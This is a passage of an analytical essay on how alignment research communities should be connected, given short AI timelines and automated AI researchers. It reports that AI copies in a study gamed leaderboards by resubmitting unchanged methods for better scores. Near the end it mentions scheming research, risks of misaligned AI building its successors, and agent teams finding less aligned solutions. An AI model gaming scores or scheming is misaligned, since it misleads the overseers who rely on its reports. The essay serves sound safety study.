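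A related argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across many domains. If AGI is near, the argument goes, researchers should strengthen existing proposals and persuade companies to use them rather than each start afresh. A reply to *PSA* partly supports this, calling it a huge mistake to think that incremental work doesn't help, although its author also thinks people underrate foundational work.

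An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Ten researchers have ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, and one person needs 30 years to test an approach. They can each test a different approach, or all test the same one and then move on to the next. The table gives the chance that they have found one that works by a given year (own arithmetic).

| Arrangement | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
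|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, exactly 30 years each | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Separate, 30 years on average but highly variable | 44% | 64% | 74% |
| Together, ten times as fast as one person | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Together, three times as fast | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Together, no faster | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Putting everyone on the same approach is the better plan for a short deadline if ten people are about ten times as fast as one. If they are only three times as fast, it is still better when each approach takes a fixed amount of work, but worse at every date in the table when completion times vary a lot. The complaint that researchers don't build on each other's work therefore weakens the case for concentrating them, because most of them would be wasted if extra people barely speed up an approach.

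Some of the approaches that the example treats as rivals may turn out to be complementary. One reply on the forums compares them to a tunnel dug from both ends by teams that can't see each other until late. Derex and Boyd's experiment supports keeping such approaches separate for a while, but someone then has to notice that they fit together.

Completion times could also change if AI systems did more of the searching. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that communities of differing AI systems could explore rival approaches in parallel, so that what would be a delay of years in human research takes only a little computation. The argument is about research in general. In alignment, people would still have to decide whether to trust the answer, and they might be trying to find out whether the same kind of system that produced it can be trusted.

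### Small groups with links between them

Some forum contributors argue for many small, tight-knit groups connected through central hubs. They compare these groups to plant populations adapting to different soils. If the populations constantly interbreed, none can become well suited to its own soil. Similarly, a researcher who tries to keep up with every popular topic has less time for her own, and people hesitate to develop ideas that their peers haven't yet approved. On this view, not everyone needs to be right, as long as one group finds a solution that everybody else can verify.

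This resembles Fang and colleagues' best arrangement and the partly connected groups that did well in the experiments. It also includes the time that contact takes, which the simulations leave out by letting researchers read everything instantly.

The hubs help only if the people at the centre also learn from those at the edge, as in Shore and colleagues' murder mystery. A forum that mostly spreads prominent members' views would lack this advantage. A misguided group's mistakes can also affect people outside it. For example, an AI company that wrongly trusts its own safety method can release a system that affects everyone.

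The argument also depends on the solution being easy to verify. Designs are easy to verify in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but solutions to alignment may not be.

### When a result reaches people but doesn't persuade them

*Disagreements about Alignment* argues that experiments may never settle which approach is right. Researchers can't test a method on AGI before AGI exists, and they may have to get alignment right on the first attempt. Some think a method that works on today's systems is likely to work on AGI, while others think tests on today's systems reveal almost nothing about whether it will.

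More contact doesn't resolve this kind of dispute. Suppose two researchers each give a method a 10% chance of working on AGI, then see the same ten successful tests on current systems. The first thinks each success is 1.5 times as likely if the method will also work on AGI, so her belief rises to 86%. The second thinks a success is equally likely either way, so his stays at 10% (own arithmetic).

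The post therefore calls for deliberate work on the foundations of each approach. Researchers would set out their assumptions more clearly, invite others to attack them and perhaps hold conferences about them. They would try to agree on whether an approach would help to align AGI if it succeeded, but not necessarily on which approach is the most promising. The post explicitly opposes having everybody work in the same direction and recommends generating more approaches.

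This would make each link more useful without reducing diversity. The post acknowledges the risk that a dominant journal or newsletter could give one group's views too much weight. Others in the field expect the problem to shrink without special effort, because the risks and the promising directions should become clearer as AI improves. That may be right for failures that show up in weaker systems, but not for any that appear only in AGI.

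Alignment researchers sometimes don't share a goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of alignment. It may mean that a system reliably does its task, that it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, or that it doesn't pursue aims of its own against human interests. Getting a model to make fewer false statements is progress in the first sense. But it also makes the system more competent, so someone worried about AI taking control may object to it unless it comes with specific safeguards.

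Jha and colleagues propose separate conferences and pools of reviewers for these goals, while Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed review panels for safety and ethics. Separate reviewers make sense for judging work with different goals. They would do more harm if they divided people with rival answers to the same question, because each side could keep approving its own work. Roytburg and Miller have a better case on methods. They suggest, for example, that interpretability tools from safety research could help ethics researchers audit algorithms, which wouldn't require the two fields to agree on what matters most.

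### Separation that nobody planned

Separating groups on purpose would mean giving them different approaches and making sure they compared results later. Refine, a research incubator started by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, shared part of this aim because it tried to help people create their own research agendas. Most of the separation in the field seems to have other causes.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. These mundane reasons have nothing to do with protecting a promising idea, and they don't indicate when the separation would end.

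Secrecy is worse than a missing link in the models because it can be selective. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of a safety method, ten encouraging and ten discouraging. If each result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the basic bandit example, someone who sees all 20 ends up where she started. If the company publishes every encouraging study but only half of the others, a reader who began with 50% confidence in the method reaches 88% (own arithmetic). This kind of filter misleads people for as long as it operates, whereas a ring only delays news. It can also reduce exploration. According to the former employee who described the review process, people avoid projects that they don't expect to be allowed to publish.

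Competition is another obstacle. Companies can read everything that outsiders publish while keeping their own best models closed. Even when a company publishes a result, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test, and so unable to produce new evidence that might correct the claim.

In the successful sparse networks, results travel slowly but arrive in full, and the people who receive them can act on them. A count of links or groups can't show whether alignment research has this kind of contact. Groups that lack it are closer to Fang's isolated groups, or to the camps in Wu and O'Connor's review that no longer learn from each other.

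### Insular and well connected at once

Transformer's main criticism is that a small, homogeneous community has cut itself off from outside scrutiny and concentrated its research on a few topics. It cites the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls this enthusiasm misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of funders close to it. Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to the topic keep reinventing existing methods. But the field doesn't always move together. Google DeepMind recently announced that it was pulling back from some of its work in this area.

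The article also describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper compares scheming research with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. Much of the scheming research comes from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed AGI might be near.

The defence of insularity is that it saves time. Researchers who know one another can just send a message, but they have to vet a stranger's work first. This is an advantage under a deadline, as Transformer acknowledges. Its evidence that insularity does harm is mainly interviews and examples, so it is hard to say how much good research insularity has caused the field to miss.

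An insular field gets little of the benefit that sparse networks have in the models. Its members have few links to outsiders but many to each other, so a disappointing result can still discourage them all at once. They may also start out with similar beliefs. In a fully connected community of 600 researchers whose starting beliefs vary as randomly as in Zollman's simulations, the chance of wrongly abandoning a good method is below 0.2%. If the 600 learned from the same mentors and forums and have only 20 independent starting beliefs between them, the upper limit on that chance rises to about 5% (own arithmetic). Recruiting people with different views would lower the limit without slowing anyone down.

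Research groups that share a funder can become alike even if they never talk to each other. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given over $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. A funder of that size can narrow the field if applicants propose what they think it likes, but it could also pay a few groups to continue with neglected approaches.

Some kinds of contact would help the field without pushing it towards a single approach. Companies could publish discouraging results as readily as encouraging ones and let outsiders test their models. Groups with rival approaches could agree in advance on which results would change their minds. They could then keep unfinished work to themselves for a year or two and still be able to persuade one another afterwards.

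## Short AI timelines as a deadline on alignment research

Whether alignment researchers have time for a year or two of separate work depends on how much longer their work can affect the outcome. Current forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Some of these events could end the period in which alignment research is useful, while others might make the research more productive.

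### What the forecasts date

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Alignment research would continue after that point. Automated programming should help researchers run experiments faster, but people would still choose the questions.

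A more relevant event is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

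If the first superhuman AI researchers are trustworthy, they could start the most productive period alignment research has ever had. But Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. In that case, 2027 is the deadline specifically for working out how to tell whether these systems can be trusted. A company needs to know this before it hands its research over to them, so the time for useful work may end some months before the forecast date.

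The forecast has changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before, and Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed after August mainly because of a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, an effect of that size by November had less than a 4% chance.

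METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and many alignment problems are not well specified. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when fitted only to the November estimate, and a later date when also fitted to an estimate for May.

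Other forecasts, made before METR's report, give later dates. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both questions depend on whether a system passes certain tests, which could happen before or after any change in who does AI research.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates for AGI, based on surveys of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A few occupations that are hard to automate could delay that for years after AI had taken over AI research, so the time left for useful alignment research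 could end long before 2050 even if these forecasts are right.

Past forecasting errors give some reason to distrust the longest AI timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. However, a forecaster can misjudge 18 months of progress and still be right that the last steps will be hard.

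### From years to rounds

The table shows how many complete rounds of research fit between 1 December 2026 and each date (own arithmetic). Six months is a plausible time for a team to finish a project, share it and react to other people's results, while two months would be fast.

| Date | Event | Six-month rounds | Two-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | 2 | 6 |
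| Mid-2028 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 3 | 9 |
| August 2028 | Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | 3 | 10 |
| October 2032 | First general AI system (Metaculus) | 11 | 35 |
| Start of 2050 | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 46 | 138 |

In Lazer and Friedman's search for a design, researchers connected in a line overtook those in a complete network around round 16. Reaching that round would take about 32 months if each round took two months, and about eight years if each took six. The dates in 2027 and 2028 are too early in either case. October 2032 allows enough time only if rounds take two months, and 2050 allows enough in both cases.

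In the bandit model with 100 researchers, the cycle took 1,977 rounds to converge, far more than any of these dates allows. Even the complete network took 20 rounds. On a question that hard, a field with a 2028 deadline would probably still be divided whichever network it had, so the choice of network would affect only how much its members had learned by then.

The forecast dates also leave it uncertain which round will be the last. If we treat each date as a median and assume the same chance of running out of time in every round, the expected number of rounds left is the median number divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the median. A median at the end of 2027 gives about 3 expected rounds if each lasts six months, or 9 if each lasts two months. A median at the start of 2050 gives about 67 or 200, respectively (own arithmetic).

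In the design search, the break-even horizon was 23, 72 or 168 rounds, depending on the size of the dense network's early lead. The 2027 forecast leaves fewer rounds than any of these horizons. The 2050 forecast leaves more rounds than all three if each round lasts two months, but exceeds only the shortest horizon if each round lasts six months.

In the bandit model, the horizon was about 10,000 rounds for six researchers and 221,000 for a hundred. On problems like that, a sparse network would be the wrong choice even for a field that expected to have until 2050, so shorter AI timelines don't change the choice. They matter much more for design problems, where keeping groups apart helps most if there is enough time.

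### What a round stands for

These comparisons are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because a simulated round has no fixed length in months. In the bandit model, the same amount of work takes fewer rounds when each round has more trials.

In the design search, a researcher can test only one change per round. A real team that publishes twice a year may try hundreds of changes between papers, while another may need several papers to establish that one change helped. Six months of alignment research could therefore correspond to many simulated rounds or to a fraction of one.

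Comparing the two networks' times with each other avoids this problem. In the community of 100, the cycle took about 99 times as long as the complete network. At that ratio, if an open field would settle a similar question in a year, a ring would need about 99 years. A ring could finish before the end of 2027 only if an open field could settle the question in about four days (own arithmetic).

### A mistake that nobody can undo

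A wrong consensus is rare in the models with 100 researchers, but in alignment it might be irreversible. If researchers wrongly agree that a method works, a company may rely on it to release a system that nobody can later control. Suppose such a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a correct consensus does good. The earlier calculation then gives a break-even horizon of about 890 rounds for 100 researchers, still more than four times the 200 available under the most generous forecast here. If the harm is more than about 113 times the good, the field does better to reach its deadline undecided than to accept the complete network's answer.

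But an undecided field protects people only if companies wait for it to decide. Let $u$ be the chance that a company releases a dangerous system while researchers still disagree, and let $C$ again be the loss from a wrong consensus. An unsettled field is then worth $-uC$ instead of 0. For the complete network of six with a reliability of 0.80, it is better to remain undecided only if

$$C>\frac{0.80}{0.20-u}.$$

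The mistake has to be more than four times as bad as success is good if $u$ is 0, more than eight times if $u$ is 0.10, and more than sixteen times if $u$ is 0.15. If $u$ is 0.20 or above, no loss is large enough. With 100 researchers, the limit on $u$ is only 0.0088 (own arithmetic).

If researchers disagree, a company with competitors may well take that as permission to go ahead. The risk of an irreversible mistake is therefore a good reason for slow research if a regulator or a binding agreement makes companies wait, but a weak one otherwise.

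### A deadline that people can move

The deadline depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

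If a slowdown moved the deadline from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028, the field would have 4 six-month rounds instead of 2, or 12 two-month rounds instead of 6. A second extra year would bring the totals to 6 and 18 (own arithmetic). Only the 18 two-month rounds would extend past the crossing at round 16, and only just. A slowdown of a year or two would be valuable for many reasons, but it would not by itself give a sparse field enough time.

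How researchers are connected may also affect the chance of a slowdown in AI development. Governments and companies are unlikely to agree to one while researchers dispute whether it is necessary, so researchers may gain time by agreeing quickly on a danger. But if they quickly agree on a method that doesn't work, governments and companies will have one less reason to wait, and the deadline may come sooner.

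Sharing findings can also bring the deadline closer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that explaining what drives the acceleration might show others how to go faster. Sharing alignment findings that make models more useful could have the same effect.

In the earlier formula for a random deadline, $(1-h)^T$ is close to $e^{-hT}$ when the chance $h$ of running out of time per round is small, so the chance of succeeding in time depends on the product of $h$ and the number of rounds $T$ until success. If sharing a finding makes the research twice as fast, it is worthwhile as long as it less than doubles $h$, assuming that reliability stays the same (own arithmetic). Some findings may fail this test, which would justify withholding them but not cutting links in general.

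### Evidence that goes out of date

In the models, a result from the first round is still good evidence in the thousandth, but in AI research the systems change while people are studying them. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed an update within the year. When the report came out, AI models trained to reason through problems were new and their implications uncertain, and by the update they were ordinary tools. Over the same months, the best score on a very difficult exam written by experts rose from about 5% to 25%.

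Models now replace one another faster. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A two-month study might describe a model the company had already replaced internally. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each faster generation leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

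Stale evidence can prevent researchers in a sparse network from ever reaching a firm conclusion. Suppose a researcher sees $n$ batches of results per round, and a fraction $e$ of her accumulated evidence stops being relevant each round. However long she works, she never has more than about $n/e$ batches' worth of current evidence. On Zollman's hard problem, she needs roughly 1,150 batches to raise her confidence in the better method from 50% to 99.99%.

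If everyone is using that method, a member of a cycle sees three batches a round, so she can never become that sure if more than 0.26% of her evidence expires each round. In a complete network of 100, the limit is 8.7%. Accepting less certainty would raise both limits, but the complete network's limit would still be about 33 times the cycle's (own arithmetic).

A diversity of approaches can also become more valuable when AI models change. A new generation of models may make the leading approach useless, and a field that has put everyone on that approach must then start again. Suppose an approach takes four rounds to develop, the deadline is in six rounds, and the leading approach fails after three. A replacement started then would be finished one round too late, while one developed from the start would need only one more round (own arithmetic). A funder can pay some researchers to work on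 alternatives without cutting any links between researchers.

Some research stays relevant longer than tests of particular models. Broad questions, such as how to look inside a model or keep it correctable, have changed less than the models themselves. Theoretical work on these questions may apply to several generations of models, so a group could pursue it separately for longer before its results went out of date.

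### Working for the early dates

A field that doesn't know its deadline has to decide which possible dates to prepare for. One reason to prioritize early dates is that only people working now can help with them, whereas many later researchers can help with the late ones.

Suppose the deadline is either one year or 23 years away, 600 people work on the problem until then, and every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. The field will have done 600 person-years of work by the early deadline and 13,800 by the late one, so an extra person-year adds 23 times as much in the early case. Work that helps only in the early case is then a better use of a researcher's time than work that helps only in the late case, unless the early deadline has a probability below about 4% (own arithmetic). The calculation ignores past work, which would reduce the ratio, and future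 growth of the field, which would increase it.

This argument doesn't apply to work that takes a long time no matter how many people join. An approach that needs 20 years of successive steps must start by 2030 to be ready in 2050, and hiring more people in 2045 can't make up for a late start. Such projects are also the best suited to separate groups. They wouldn't be ready by 2027 anyway, so they lose little by being slow, and if timelines turn out to be long, they can gain from the later crossing. People working on problems that must be solved by 2027 have much stronger reasons to share their results as they go.

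### Research rounds of an hour or two

If AI systems do the research, a round could become much shorter. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether language models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic reports that its AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

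Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful behaviour). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. In each round, a copy read a survey of the literature and the other copies' results, proposed a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the method on several tests by what fraction of the way it moved the model from its original behaviour to perfect behaviour.

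Each search lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. If a search ran for the full 48 hours, each copy completed a round about every 1.6 hours. The table uses that rate to convert the earlier simulated results into time (own arithmetic).

| Simulated result | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Line overtakes the complete network in the design search | 16 | 26 hours |
| Cycle of 100 converges in the bandit model | 1,977 | 4.3 months |
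| Break-even horizon for six researchers in the bandit model | 10,000 | 1.8 years |
| Break-even horizon for 100 researchers in the bandit model | 221,000 | 40 years |

At this speed, a sparse network would have plenty of time for a design search, even with a deadline in 2027. A large community with a hard bandit problem would still need more time than any of the forecasts here allow.

This speed may not be available where alignment research needs it most. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. They expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. If each round took a week, the crossing in the design search would take nearly four months.

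The automated researchers were effective on the problems they did study. The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the original model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the automated researchers overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and because picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the automated researchers' results.

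### Copies that share their findings

The study includes one small test of links between copies. On sycophancy, five copies that could read one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap in their first 150 scored methods, compared with 17.1% for five copies that couldn't.

We would expect this when time is short, but the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once for their comparison, and when they repeated a version, its results varied more than the versions differed from each other. Copies with a literature survey but no internet access reached 29.4%, better than those with everything. There is no obvious reason why losing internet access would help, so chance probably explains much of the difference between versions.

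Copies that shared findings also tended to use similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity to the dominant literature on each problem, which all the copies read.

Chen and colleagues then tried to create variety by giving the copies different starting points. The teams worked on jailbreaks. Some received no human idea, some received one idea shared by all five copies, and some received five different ideas, with seven runs of each kind. To measure variety, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of each stretch of eleven methods. The entropy is 0 bits if all the methods belong to one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common.

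Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, the variety of about 3.7 equally common families, while teams with one idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the variety when ten out of eleven methods are in the same family (own arithmetic). The three kinds of team had scores too close to tell apart.

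Different starting ideas are therefore not enough to preserve variety when everyone can see who is ahead. The members of Lazer and Friedman's complete network also started with different designs, but soon all had the same one. Because the copies shared their results, the experiment doesn't show how long their five ideas would have lasted in isolation. A better test would keep the copies apart until a set date and then merge their work. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a third-party summary of the earlier Anthropic study, reports that varied starting prompts prevented convergence in that study, so the outcome may also depend on the problem.

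More variety didn't reliably produce better methods. Across the ten problems, variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. In two further searches, an AI judge rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. The winning methods scored at least as well as before on the tests the copies were trying to improve. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, however, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was only slightly safer than no training.

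Extra time didn't always help either. In a week-long search on a much larger model, twelve automated researchers found their best solution 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions replaced it. They may have been stuck on a local peak. But some submissions scored higher, and Chen and colleagues rejected all of them for refusing too many harmless requests, so the limit may have been that requirement rather than a lack of new ideas.

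### Separate copies with the same blind spots

Cutting links between copies of one model can still protect them from bad luck. Zollman's researcher D, working alone, gives up the better treatment with a probability of 0.44. Ten copies of her that share every result act as one, and can run as great a risk as she does alone. If they work separately, they get different results, and the chance that all ten give up the better treatment is about 0.03% (own arithmetic). At least one copy then almost always has good evidence to pass on when they merge.

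Separating copies of a model doesn't help with mistakes that come from the model itself. Suppose each copy overlooks a fatal flaw in a method 40% of the time. If ten copies make independent errors, they all miss the flaw in about one case in 10,000. If half of each copy's errors come from a shared blind spot, they all miss it in 20% of cases, whether or not they can see one another's work (own arithmetic).

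*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that this kind of error could occur even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research involves vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. The research might look convincing but contain a critical mistake that both the people and the AI systems missed, leaving developers confident in a system they had failed to align.

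Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing problems with measurable scores, but one team still went wrong by relying on a shared test. The team was asked to improve a model's resistance to hidden instructions, and it used a single test to measure progress. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The fault was in the test, as it was in the stain in Palmer's ulcer study, so more copies, or fewer links between them, would not have revealed the mistake as long as every copy relied on the same test.

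A shared leaderboard can spread lucky results as well as knowledge. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these a copy had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. Without checks for this kind of cheating, a lucky score could lead every copy in the wrong direction, as early bad luck does in Zollman's complete network. Links between AI systems may also affect how they behave. In a separate study, Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

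Automated research probably benefits more from different tests and different models than from missing links between researchers. The copies in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so having several teams work on the same problem with separate tests would be cheap. If their answers conflicted, people would still have to find out which team was wrong, and that could take much longer than the research.
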